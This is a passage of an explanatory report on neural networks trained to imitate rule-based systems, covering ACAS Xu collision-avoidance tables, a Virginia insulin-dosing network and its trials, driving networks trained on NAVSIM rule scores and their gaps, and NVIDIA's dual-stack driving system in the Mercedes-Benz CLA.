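The hybrids are always right at the grid points. When a state falls between grid points, the system rounds it to the nearest one, so the network never receives an intermediate input. The rounding removes the smooth interpolation that Julian and colleagues credited for their first network's lower collision rate.

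The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their hybrids with ACAS X, a much larger system that needs 4 GiB. Storing the best advisory for each grid point in one byte would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both lists would be smaller than the corresponding hybrids and give the same output. A more compact format could reduce the VCAS hybrid to an estimated 20 MiB, and the networks may be more useful at full scale, but these experiments do not establish that.

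The tables can also be compressed without a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) converts the ACAS Xu tables into branching sequences of yes-or-no tests and compares the result with networks and the original tables on embedded computers.

Exact agreement with the table is an advantage for certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to show how well a network will perform on inputs outside its training data. Statistical estimates are usually too loose for this, but Christensen and colleagues can check every permitted input. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* makes a similar argument for ACAS Xu under a planned industry standard. In both, the table is the specification, so the hybrid meets it by matching the table.

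### When the table itself is wrong

These hybrids can correct a disagreement between the network and the table, such as the counterexample to property 8, but not an advisory that is wrong in the table itself, because the network learned that advisory from the table and the check treats it as correct. Even perfect agreement between the network and the table is therefore not independent evidence of safety.

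The table is not perfectly safe. In simulations with sensor noise, Julian and colleagues recorded 14.7 near collisions per 100,000 encounters when using the table, and a network that copied it exactly would have the same rate. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* proves the advice of ACAS X itself safe only for certain encounter geometries and under stated assumptions.

Some of those assumptions concern sensors. Christensen and colleagues' hybrids are for airspace where every aircraft broadcasts its position. If an intruder's transmitter fails, neither the network nor the table gets any data about that aircraft. If the transmitter reports a position half a mile to one side, both compute an advisory for the wrong position. In either case, the aircraft may collide even if the network and the table agree exactly.

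ACAS Xu allows for ordinary measurement error by considering several possible states, weighting each by its probability and adding up the scores for each advisory. It can also add scores to handle several intruders at once. The hybrids of Christensen and colleagues match the table's choice in any single state, but they keep only the best advisory at each point and discard the scores, so they could not combine states or intruders in this way.

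The scores also depend on the optimisation model's assumed probabilities for how the pilot and the intruder behave, so they can be misleading if a pilot responds later than assumed or an intruder manoeuvres differently. Bak and Tran point out that no advisory can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that is trying to collide. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, describe the operating conditions for such a system in more detail than earlier work did, including the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. None of these is among the table's seven inputs.

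Comparing the network with the table can't reveal faults that they share, so engineers have to test for collisions instead. Bak and Tran's backward search should suit the newer hybrids, because it only needs to run the controller on a finite set of rounded inputs. Running the search on the table as well would show which near collisions came from compression and which came from the training labels.

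## An insulin controller trained to copy a conventional algorithm

The ACAS Xu networks learned to reproduce a table of scores. Researchers at the University of Virginia similarly trained a network to reproduce the doses of an existing insulin algorithm, then tested the network on people.

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose, usually every five minutes. The goal is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Years of high glucose damage the body, while severely low glucose can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness within hours. Most commercial systems are hybrids that adjust the background dose on their own but require the user to enter meals.

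### Limiting a dose that cannot be withdrawn

As in the insulin simulation by Phan and colleagues, the strongest action left to a rules layer is to stop the pump, because nothing can withdraw insulin once it is delivered. Developers automated this step first. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports that early systems suspended insulin when glucose was low or falling, and later ones added automatic increases.

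A rules layer also has to limit each dose beforehand. A simple rule for insulin on top of the background dose might be:

largest extra dose = (glucose − 120) / S − insulin on board,

where S is the fall in glucose that one unit causes, and insulin on board is insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. (The rule and its numbers are invented.) Suppose S is 40 mg/dL, glucose is 200 and 1.5 units are on board. The limit is 80 / 40 − 1.5 = 0.5 units, so if the network proposes 3 units, the pump delivers 0.5. At a glucose of 160 the result is negative and the rule allows no extra insulin.

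This rule is easy to check, but it depends on an accurate sensor. If the sensor reads 200 when the true value is 100, the rule still allows half a unit. The rule also doesn't account for food, so it would hold back insulin that a person needs for a meal they have just eaten.

*GlucOS* (2024) applies the same separation to a whole insulin system. It divides the software into critical and non-critical components and proves the most critical ones correct. The system can use any prediction algorithm, including a deep neural network, and is meant to handle wrong predictions, even from a model built to do harm.

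### The original algorithm

The Virginia algorithm uses model predictive control. Every five minutes it estimates the state of the person's body from recent glucose readings and insulin doses. It then predicts how glucose would respond to different sequences of future doses and selects the sequence that minimizes an objective function. The pump delivers only the first dose in that sequence before the algorithm recalculates.

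Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, give the cost of a sequence as a sum over its steps:

cost = Σ [Q × (glucose − reference)² + κ × η² + λ × dose²].

The reference is a path to 120 mg/dL, and the dose is measured relative to the person's background rate. The variable η is how far predicted glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, so the middle term penalises low glucose. The weight Q shrinks as insulin on board grows, which lets the algorithm respond strongly when glucose first rises after a meal and hold back later.

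The optimisation also has hard limits that keep the total rate between 0 and 1 unit per minute and successive doses in the planned sequence within 0.05 units per minute of each other.

The upper limit of one unit a minute is generous. It allows 5 units before the next calculation, which would lower glucose by 200 mg/dL for the person in the invented example. To protect against lows, the algorithm penalizes a predicted glucose below 70 mg/dL but does not forbid it. Its cautious dosing therefore comes mostly from the cost function, and a network that copies the algorithm has to learn to dose cautiously from examples.

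### Making the copy

Solving this optimisation every five minutes takes memory and battery power that a small pump may not have. A trained network needs only a short, fixed series of multiplications.

Castillo and colleagues produced training data by running the algorithm on 100 virtual patients in the university's diabetes simulator. They varied the size, timing and absorption speed of meals, the type of physical activity, the type of insulin and the patients' insulin sensitivity. The runs totaled 4.5 million simulated days and about 1.3 billion examples, each pairing a patient's state with the algorithm's dose.

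Most of these examples were nearly identical, because glucose is usually in an ordinary state. A network trained on all of them would be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones. Castillo and colleagues therefore kept an example only if it differed enough from every example already kept. They measured the difference between examples i and j as

J = (distance between states)² + w × (doseᵢ − doseⱼ)².

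The second term preserves detail where a small change in the patient's state changes the dose a lot. At one setting, adding it increased the filtered set from 53 million to 83 million examples. But it also cut the largest dose difference between any example and its nearest kept neighbour from 315 to about 3, in the paper's units. Networks trained on filtered data were about four times as accurate as those trained on the raw data.

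Later simulations added little new information. The coarsest filter discarded 98 percent of examples from the last 50 simulations as too similar to earlier ones, and the finest discarded 76 percent. Castillo and colleagues take this as a sign that the original set contained almost all the necessary information. That conclusion applies only to situations the simulator produces, and their list of simulated disturbances does not include sensor faults.

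The network takes estimates of glucose, insulin at several points in the body and the effect of disturbances such as meals. It also takes the rate at which glucose is changing and the insulin on board, and it outputs the next dose. Conventional software still computes the estimates from the sensor readings, so the network replaces only the optimisation.

Castillo and colleagues do not describe a separate rules layer around the network. Their overview of network designs includes a projection step, which moves an output to the nearest permitted value, but they mention only ordinary layers when describing the insulin network. The limits in the original optimisation shaped the training doses, but this does not guarantee that the network's outputs will stay within them for every input. The previous dose is not among the listed inputs, so the network cannot directly limit the change from one delivered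 dose to the next.

Running the original algorithm alongside the network as a check would cancel the saving in computing power. A fixed dose limit, or a rule that stops the pump at low glucose, would need almost no computing power.

### Two sessions in a hotel

Boris Kovatchev, who directs the university's Center for Diabetes Technology, and his colleagues compared the network with the original algorithm in a randomised crossover trial. Seventeen people enrolled and 15 took part. The 15 were ten women and five men aged 22 to 68, who had lived with diabetes for 7 to 58 years. All were already using automated insulin delivery.

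Each participant spent 20 hours in a hotel with each controller, in random order. According to the registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, each stay included an 18-hour supervised experiment, with the same meals and activities both times. The researchers set up the controllers using a week of data from each participant's own pump. Participants and staff knew which controller was running.

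| | Network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86% | 87% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Variation in glucose (standard deviation / mean) | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |
| Computing demand | one sixth of the original's | – |

The difference in time below 70 mg/dL amounts to about two minutes per person over 18 hours. When the researchers gave both controllers identical inputs, the recommended doses differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. Even if every difference had gone in the same direction, the total would have been about 0.6 units over 18 hours. The controllers could still have disagreed by much more than the average at a particular moment.

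The sixfold saving is far smaller than the one Castillo and colleagues report for a 41 kB network, which ran 180 times as fast as the original algorithm. They do not explain the difference.

### Rare harms

The crossover design makes good use of a small group, because each person serves as their own comparison. Fifteen people are enough to show that the network works with a real pump and sensor and has no gross fault in ordinary use. According to the registry record, though, the trial did not have the statistical power to test whether the network is no worse than the original algorithm.

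The trial says very little about rare harms. Even if a serious event happened in 18 percent of sessions, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 15 sessions:

0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05.

The network controlled insulin for about 270 hours in total, or 11 days. If it caused one serious event per ten years of use, a trial would need about 30 person-years, such as 30 people using it for a year, for a 95 percent chance of observing at least one.

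The participants were also less likely than average to come to harm. The trial excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the previous year, and anyone who had recently had ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. Excluding them is sensible for a first test on people, but a wrong dose matters most for these patients.

### Meals, exercise and faulty sensors

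The network's designers judged it by how closely it matched the original, so it should share the original's weaknesses as well as its strengths. The best documented weakness of automated insulin delivery is its handling of unannounced meals. Injected insulin acts slowly, so a dose given once the sensor shows glucose rising is already late. UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *Diabetes Closed-Loop Project 6 (DCLP6)* (2021), a protocol for testing the original type of algorithm with and without meal announcements, calls missed meal doses a major impediment to glucose control.

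A Tandem system with model predictive control, a commercial product that grew out of the Virginia research, has a similar difficulty. *The CRUMB study*, registered in 2026, gave breakfasts to 20 children and adolescents who used either this system or a Medtronic one. After unannounced breakfasts, glucose rose less in the first two hours with the Medtronic system. Different children used each system, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

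Automatic meal detection can help, but a false detection is dangerous because the pump may deliver insulin for food the user hasn't eaten. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a network that took an average of 25.9 minutes to detect a meal. It missed about one meal in six, and about one in six of its detections was false. Limiting the dose that follows a detection would reduce the harm from a false one, but glucose would rise higher after large meals.

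Exercise can lower glucose while insulin from an earlier dose is still active. The simulated training days included physical activity and meals without a manual dose, so the network had examples of how the original algorithm responds to each. In the hotel trial, participants did the same activities under both controllers. But the registry record lists no separate outcomes for exercise, unannounced meals or sensor faults, so the overall result of 86 percent against 87 percent does not show how well the network handles any of them.

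However, every dose depends on the same sensor. If it reads too high, the original algorithm and a perfect copy both recommend too much insulin, and a rule that stops the pump at low glucose does not trigger. Only another measurement can reveal the error. After a review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the 2021 protocol added fingerstick blood tests as a safeguard.

### A smaller network at home

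The Virginia group tested unannounced meals in its next trial, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025). In random order, six adults spent a week with their usual care and a week with AIDANET, a new system that can dose for meals the user hasn't announced. A separate module detects that the person is eating and delivers a quick first dose, according to BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET*. Participants spent about 36 hours in a hotel and then went home under remote monitoring, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*.

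| | Usual care | AIDANET |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 168 mg/dL | 161.3 mg/dL |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 63.3% | 66.4% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% |

There were no serious adverse events. Time below 70 mg/dL rose from about 13 to 23 minutes a day, but with only six people, this small increase could easily be due to chance. The AIDANET week also included one day of carbohydrate counting and one day of a simplified meal dose, so the results in the table are not from fully automatic dosing alone.

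The usual care was a commercial hybrid system, so this trial did not compare the network with the algorithm it copied. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports a retrospective comparison of the two. The new network took up 11 kB, against about 3,500 kB for the previous version, and 99 percent of its small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. With a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1 percent amounts to about three doses a day, and the review does not give the largest error among them. The doses were identical when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, possibly because both controllers deliver nothing at that level. The lows that a controller can still prevent result from doses given earlier, when glucose is higher.

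Software without a neural network can also manage without meal announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a trial of open-source software with 16 adolescents at a residential camp. They spent 79.9 to 83.3 percent of the time in the target range, depending on whether they entered carbohydrates, announced meals roughly or announced nothing. The setting and participants were too different for a direct comparison with AIDANET.

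The wider evidence is still limited. Rodrigues and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and found only seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin management, and several of these did not involve a network controlling a pump. They conclude that such systems appear safe, but note the small samples and short follow-up, which leave rare harms largely untested.

Two of the Virginia networks have received an Investigational Device Exemption from the FDA, which allows researchers to test an unapproved device on people but not to sell it. Kovatchev describes a further step in the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), where the network would learn from the data of the person wearing it. Its doses would then differ from the original algorithm's by design, so the close match measured in the hotel would no longer be evidence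 that they are safe.

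## End-to-end driving networks trained on scores from driving rules

The ACAS Xu and insulin networks took in a few measurements, such as distances, speeds or glucose levels. An end-to-end driving network takes in camera images, sometimes with lidar (laser scanner) readings, and outputs a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. Engineers usually trained such networks to copy recorded human driving, but since 2024 some have also trained them on rule scores, which a fixed program computes for each possible path.

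A scoring program uses these rules to grade paths in advance, and the network learns to predict the grades from images. On the road, the car relies on those predictions without a check against the rules, so the scoring program supplies training labels but isn't a rules layer. Any hazard the program omits is also missing from the labels, and the best documented omission is the red light.

### The score that became a teacher

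The score comes from NAVSIM, a public benchmark for driving networks. A recorded drive contains only one path, and distance from that path is a poor measure of driving quality. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by KE:SAI, a research group involved in creating NAVSIM, points out that a car changing speed within its lane can be further from the human driver's path, on average, than one that swerves off the road.

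*NAVSIM* (2024) instead simulates the proposed path for four seconds on an overhead map of the scene. Other road users move as they did in the recording and don't react to the car. The program then computes five terms between 0 and 1:

- no at-fault collision (NC), which is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object;
- drivable area (DAC), which is 0 if the car leaves the road;
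- progress (EP), the distance covered along the route divided by the distance that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover, capped at 1;
- time to collision (TTC), which is 0 if the car ever comes too close to a crash, assuming it holds its speed and heading;
- comfort (C), which depends on limits on acceleration and on how abruptly it changes.

The overall score is

NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

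If the car hits a road user or leaves the road, its score is therefore zero, regardless of the other terms.

The human drivers' results confirm the weights. They scored 100 percent on NC, DAC and TTC, 87.5 on progress and 99.9 on comfort, which gives (437.5 + 500 + 199.8) / 12 = 94.8, the published figure. For TransFuser, a standard network trained on human driving, the same calculation on its average terms gives 80.1, but its published score is 84.0. *PlanWAM* (2026) explains that the program computes the score for each scene before averaging. One bad path often fails several terms at once, so multiplying the averages counts some failures twice.

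The exact weights seem to matter little. When the benchmark's designers weighted the terms equally, the top three entries in their first competition kept the same ranks.

### How Hydra-MDP learns from the score

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, describe the network that won that competition against 142 other teams. Li, Wang and four of their ten co-authors were affiliated with NVIDIA, the chip company. The team trained the network in three steps:

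1. They sampled 700,000 paths from recorded driving, grouped similar ones and kept one typical path from each of 8,192 groups.
2. They simulated all 8,192 paths in every training scene and stored the score for each term. The simulation used the annotated positions of all objects, not the network's own detections.
3. They trained the network to predict these scores from camera images and lidar, along with how closely each path resembled the human driver's.

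NAVSIM has about 103,000 training scenes, so this produces roughly 844 million scored paths, compared with one human path per scene. Many of the scored paths hit other cars or leave the road, which gives the network examples of bad driving without real crashes.

For each term, the training loss is

−[s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)],

where s is the score from the rules and p is the network's prediction. Suppose a path leaves the road, so s is 0. A prediction of 0.9 costs 2.30 and a prediction of 0.1 costs only 0.11.

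In use, the network predicts the terms for every path, combines them into a score and picks the path with the best score. The best weights were 0.01 to 0.1 for resemblance to human driving, 0.1 to 1 each for the collision and drivable-area terms, and 1 to 10 for the remaining terms.

The following networks all used the same design to process images and lidar.

| Training | Candidate paths | Score |
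|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 4,096 | 79.7 |
| Human driving, then a check of paths against detected objects | 4,096 | 79.9 |
| Human driving and rule scores | 4,096 | 82.6 |
| Human driving | 8,192 | 80.9 |
| Human driving and the overall rule score only | 8,192 | 80.2 |
| Human driving and separate rule scores | 8,192 | 83.0 |
| The same, with tuned weights and a progress score | 8,192 | 86.5 |

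The check in the second row resembles a rules layer because it applies a fixed cost function to the paths after the network has proposed them. It raised the score by only 0.2 points, while training on rule scores raised it by 2.9. The check had to use the network's imperfect detections, but the scoring program had the true positions. These are average scores, so they don't show how well such a check would prevent rare crashes.

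Training on the overall score alone made the network worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the score's irregular distribution. A combination of three larger networks later scored 91.0, higher than the 89.1 scored by PDM-Closed, which plans with the true positions. Li and colleagues caution that NAVSIM's version of PDM-Closed brakes inconsistently, which may have lowered its score.

### Full marks for running a red light

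The designers of NAVSIM acknowledged in their paper that the score disregards traffic lights and stop signs. To see the effect, suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m from the stop line at a red light, with no other traffic. PDM-Closed would stop at the line. (The example is invented, and all three paths are within the comfort limits.)

| Path | Distance in 4 s | Progress | Score | Score with a traffic-light term |
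|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the line | 20 m | 20 / 20 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop 5 m early | 15 m | 15 / 20 = 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hold speed through the red light | 40 m | 40 / 20, capped at 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without a traffic-light term, running a red light gets the same score as stopping correctly and a higher score than stopping early. Training on these scores alone would therefore not teach a network to choose the correct stop over running the light. Hydra-MDP also learns from human driving, so it can learn to stop from recordings of drivers who did.

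The same omission affected which scenes entered the benchmark. To remove easy scenes, the designers discarded those in which a car that held its speed and heading scored above 0.8. In the example, that car runs the red light and scores 1, so the filter would discard the scene. The benchmark therefore probably contains few approaches to a red light at an empty junction, where the missing rule matters most.

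Li and colleagues also trained Hydra-MDP without the competition score's rule against driving on the wrong side of the road, because of an implementation problem.

### Adding the missing rules

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Hydra-MDP++* that some of the paths their network planned broke traffic rules or strayed from the centre of the lane. Others pointed left in one frame and right in the next, which could make the car weave. The researchers added four terms to the teacher, for traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans.

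NAVSIM's second version, the subject of *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), made similar changes to the official score. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula as

The driving score is NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16.

*CodeWAM* (2026) and *FPD-Drive* (2026) describe the new terms:

| Term | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Driving direction (DDC) | Travel in an oncoming lane within one second: 1 below 2 m, 0.5 from 2 to 6 m, 0 beyond that |
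| Traffic lights (TLC) | Whether the car crosses a stop line on red |
| Lane keeping (LK) | Whether the car stays more than 0.5 m off the centre line for 2 s, except at intersections |
| History comfort (HC) | Whether the planned motion follows smoothly from the car's past motion |
| Extended comfort (EC) | Whether successive plans agree |

Hydra-MDP++ calculates its extended scores with slightly different definitions and weights from the official ones, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Its scores can still be used to compare networks trained with and without the added rules.

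| | Small network, original rules | Small network, added rules | Large network, original rules | Large network, added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Driving direction | 97.5 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Lane keeping | 65.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Consistency between plans | 97.4 | 97.7 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| Progress | 80.4 | 79.2 | 85.7 | 84.0 |
| Extended score | 79.5 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 84.1 |

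The clearest gains are in driving direction and lane keeping, which improved in both networks while progress fell. The overall gains of 1.1 and 0.7 points are modest. TransFuser's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across training runs that differed only in random seed, and Li and colleagues report one result per configuration.

The small network already scored 99.9 percent on traffic-light compliance without the rule, leaving only about a dozen of the 12,146 test scenes in which it could improve. TransFuser, which never trained on rule scores, also scored 99.9 percent. The networks had apparently learned about red lights from human driving, so this gap in the rules had no measurable effect on their compliance. However, the filter had probably removed many of the scenes that would have exposed an effect.

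The extended formula still has no term for stop signs. Its traffic-light checks depend on the map data, and a light missing from the scoring program's data cannot lower any path's score. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that NAVSIM's annotations give the state of traffic elements but not their precise locations.

The official evaluation also waives a rule wherever the human driver broke it. According to *PlanWAM*, if the human path scores 0 on a term, every proposed path gets 1 on that term. This is sensible when a driver has to cross the centre line to pass a parked lorry. But if the driver ran a red light, the network can also run it without losing points.

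Hand-picked thresholds are another weakness, because a car 0.49 m from the centre line can pass while one at 0.51 m fails. Jianqiang Wang's *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) converts safety rules into comparisons between pairs of risks and trains the network to preserve their order instead of reproducing exact scores. It reports fewer collisions and more completed routes in simulation. The labels become less arbitrary, but they still come from rules and so miss any hazards the rules omit.

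### A teacher with more information than the network

A rule-based teacher that uses the true position of every object can react to things that do not appear in the network's images. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this mismatch worsens the network's driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. It started with PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that reads positions and speeds directly from the simulator. A network learns to copy PDM-Lite's driving from camera and lidar data.

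Suppose PDM-Lite brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The network's images show only the van, and in most other recordings PDM-Lite drives past parked vans without braking, so the network can't tell the two situations apart. PDM-Lite also knows the exact speed of an oncoming car and can safely turn across the car's path with a small margin, but a network that has to estimate the speed may need a larger one.

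Nguyen and colleagues changed the teacher so that it

- reacted only to road users and traffic lights within the camera's view;
- braked for visible hazards nearby, even if they were not on a collision course;
- drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain;
- treated oncoming cars as larger than they were when turning across traffic.

They then collected the same amount of data and trained the same network on it. CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The table gives averages over three trained networks.

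| | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Network taught by PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Network taught by the changed teacher | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| PDM-Lite itself | 73 | 97.0 |
| Changed teacher itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The new teacher drove no better than the old one by this measure, but the network trained with it scored about 50% higher on the long routes. The gain on the short routes was small, perhaps because errors have less distance to accumulate.

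However, a teacher that no longer reacts to the hidden pedestrian gives the network no examples of that hazard. A rule to slow down wherever a parked vehicle blocks the view could restore some protection, and the network could learn it because the vehicle is visible.

This mismatch may do less harm to a network trained on rule scores than to one that copies driving. Suppose 100 scenes look identical to the network and a hidden pedestrian steps into the path in three of them. Hydra-MDP's loss is lowest when the network predicts a collision score of 0.97, which is a reasonable estimate of the risk. A network that copies actions has to choose between braking and driving on. Nguyen and colleagues tested only copied driving, so their results do not show how much hidden objects harm a network trained on scores.

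### Shortcuts

The teacher also followed a detailed route, while the network received only a single target point some distance ahead. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) had shown that networks learn to steer towards such points as a shortcut, which helps them recover from steering errors. The shortcut becomes dangerous when the point lies in the next lane, because the network may steer straight for it regardless of the traffic.

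Nguyen and colleagues changed how the network processed the target point, which raised its score on the long routes from 34.1 to 40.7. Giving it the previous, current and next target points raised the score to 42.1. The network also left its route more often, since it no longer steered back so sharply after a deviation. With more data and better sensors, the best version reached 62, still below the teacher's 73. On a different benchmark, a network scored 14.7 with the test town in its training data and 4.0 without it, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5.

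KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) describes two shortcuts in networks that learn from human driving, the target-point shortcut and one based on the car's own speed. Cars in most recordings keep roughly the same speed from one moment to the next, so a network can predict human driving well by extrapolating its current speed. A network that does this brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Headway rules like those in the Surrey experiments could still respond, because they measure the gap directly.

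KE:SAI withholds the inputs that allow these shortcuts until the network has learned to interpret the scene. Training has three stages:

1. The network learns to detect objects and the layout of the road, without driving.
2. It learns to plan a path with the car's speed as an input, but without target points.
3. It learns to use up to three target points, with each one removed at random 91 percent of the time.

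Because all three are removed in 75 percent (0.91³) of the final examples, the network still has to drive mainly from its images. Introducing target points only in the last stage worked better than providing them from the start of planner training with the same amount of computing. The network learned from about 1,800 hours of human driving and trained in under a day on eight processors. According to KE:SAI, it performs about as well as the best comparable networks on six benchmarks. It never learned from a rule-based teacher, so replacing rules with human examples evidently doesn't remove the problem of shortcuts.

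### What human recordings leave out

The main argument for rule scores is that people rarely come close to crashing, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to avoid a crash. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Waymo dataset built around rare, safety-critical events that make up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving. At that rate, KE:SAI's 1,800 hours would contain about half an hour of such events. A scoring program, in contrast, can grade thousands of dangerous paths in every ordinary scene.

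Simulation can also supply the missing situations. In a September 2026 talk summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger reported that reinforcement learning in reconstructed dangerous scenes cut collisions by 45 percent, equivalent to the effect of using 14 times as much data in the original training.

Networks trained on both human examples and rules generally do better on the first NAVSIM score than those trained on human examples alone. The three networks below use image processors of the same size, but only Hydra-MDP++ drives without lidar.

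| Network | Learned from | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | human driving | 97.7 | 92.8 | 84.0 |
| VADv2 | human driving | 97.9 | 91.7 | 83.0 |
| Hydra-MDP++ | human driving and rule scores | 97.6 | 96.0 | 86.6 |

The rule scores mainly taught the network to stay on the road. Its collision result was no better than those of the networks trained on human driving, even though avoiding collisions was one of the rules.

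Newer systems depend less on the recorded human path. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a network on scored alternatives to that path. One of its training targets is driving direction, which has no weight in the first NAVSIM score, so designers can teach a rule before the benchmark tests it. *DriveZero* (Naiyan Wang, 2026) uses no human paths as training targets. A teacher with access to the simulator's data learns by reinforcement learning in scenes built from real recordings, and a camera-only network learns from the teacher's paths. Wang claims the best results to date on both NAVSIM versions. On another benchmark, nuPlan, the teacher outscored a replay of the human drives on all three sets of scenes.

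The tests behind all these results consist largely of the same rules that some of the networks trained on. A network trained on the NAVSIM score therefore has an advantage on NAVSIM over one that learned from people, whether or not it is safer. The top scores also leave little room to measure further progress. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for a camera-only network with extra simulated training data, close to the human drivers' 94.8.

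*NAVSIM* compared its score with longer simulations in which the planner could respond to events. Its score agreed with them better than a score based on distance from the human path did. But the longer simulations used nuPlan's score, which also omits traffic lights and stop signs, so this comparison could not have revealed the red-light problem.

Fail2Drive, which Geiger described in another talk that month, tests for gaps more directly by placing unfamiliar objects and situations on 100 pairs of simulated routes. Several leading networks avoided obstacles they had memorised but ignored new ones. At least two of them, TransFuser++ and SimLingo, had learned from PDM-Lite, which can brake for any object whose position the simulator supplies. The networks, however, had learned to avoid only the kinds of object in their training data.

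## Rules layers in cars on public roads

The networks trained on rule scores choose a path without a separate check. NVIDIA and Waymo, whose networks drive on public roads, both add such a check in the car. They have publicly described its purpose, but not its exact rules or how often it intervenes. More detail is available from Mobileye, a driver-assistance company that published its safety formula in 2017, and from the investigations of two crashes in which fixed safety rules failed.

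### Two driving systems in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The Mercedes-Benz CLA is a consumer car with Level 2 driver-assistance software from NVIDIA. Level 2 means that the car steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. The software handles whole trips, including on city streets. NVIDIA announced a US launch by the end of 2026.

In NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, an end-to-end network does the core driving, and what NVIDIA calls a parallel classical safety stack runs beside it. A stack is the full chain of software from sensor readings to driving commands. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the pairing provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The second stack can therefore drive the car as well as reject the network's decisions.

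In a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained how the car switches between the two stacks. Both run all the time. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets the network drive when its confidence that the network can handle the situation safely is very high. Otherwise the classical stack drives. Huang described the classical stack as simpler, safer and fully traceable, and said it had taken six or seven years to build.

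This is the layout of the Simplex architecture, with the network as the advanced controller, the classical stack as the fallback controller and the evaluator as the decision logic. The condition for switching may differ, however. Simplex tests whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe after the network's next action, whereas Huang spoke only of confidence. Suppose the network starts to overtake on a country road and the evaluator's confidence is high. If an oncoming car then appears, the classical stack may take over too late to brake or pull back in. A test for recoverable states would have rejected the manoeuvre before it began. The evaluator may well include such a test, but Huang did not mention one, and NVIDIA's written descriptions of the CLA do not cover the evaluator.

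During a test drive with the journalist Ksenia Se, Ali Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, gave an example of how the classical stack can block a turn the network proposes. At a junction with a sign forbidding right turns on red, the network might find a gap in the traffic and propose to turn. The classical stack would detect the sign and block the turn. It also predicts the risk of collisions.

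TechInformed (2026) calls the second stack "rules-based", but NVIDIA calls it "classical", which is not quite the same. Classical driving software has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and the perception module usually contains neural networks. In Kani's example, a fixed rule could forbid the turn, but it would have no effect if the network that reads the sign misread it.

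Huang also said that every line of the car's code had a safety certificate, but the company's written claims are narrower. NVIDIA describes only the classical perception and planning stack as safety-certified. Kani lists a certificate for the company's cybersecurity process, an operating system that conforms to an automotive safety standard, and a completed assessment of the driving software against United Nations safety requirements. The CLA earned the highest overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, the European body that rates car safety. That score covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance, so it is not evidence of how well the evaluator chooses between the stacks.

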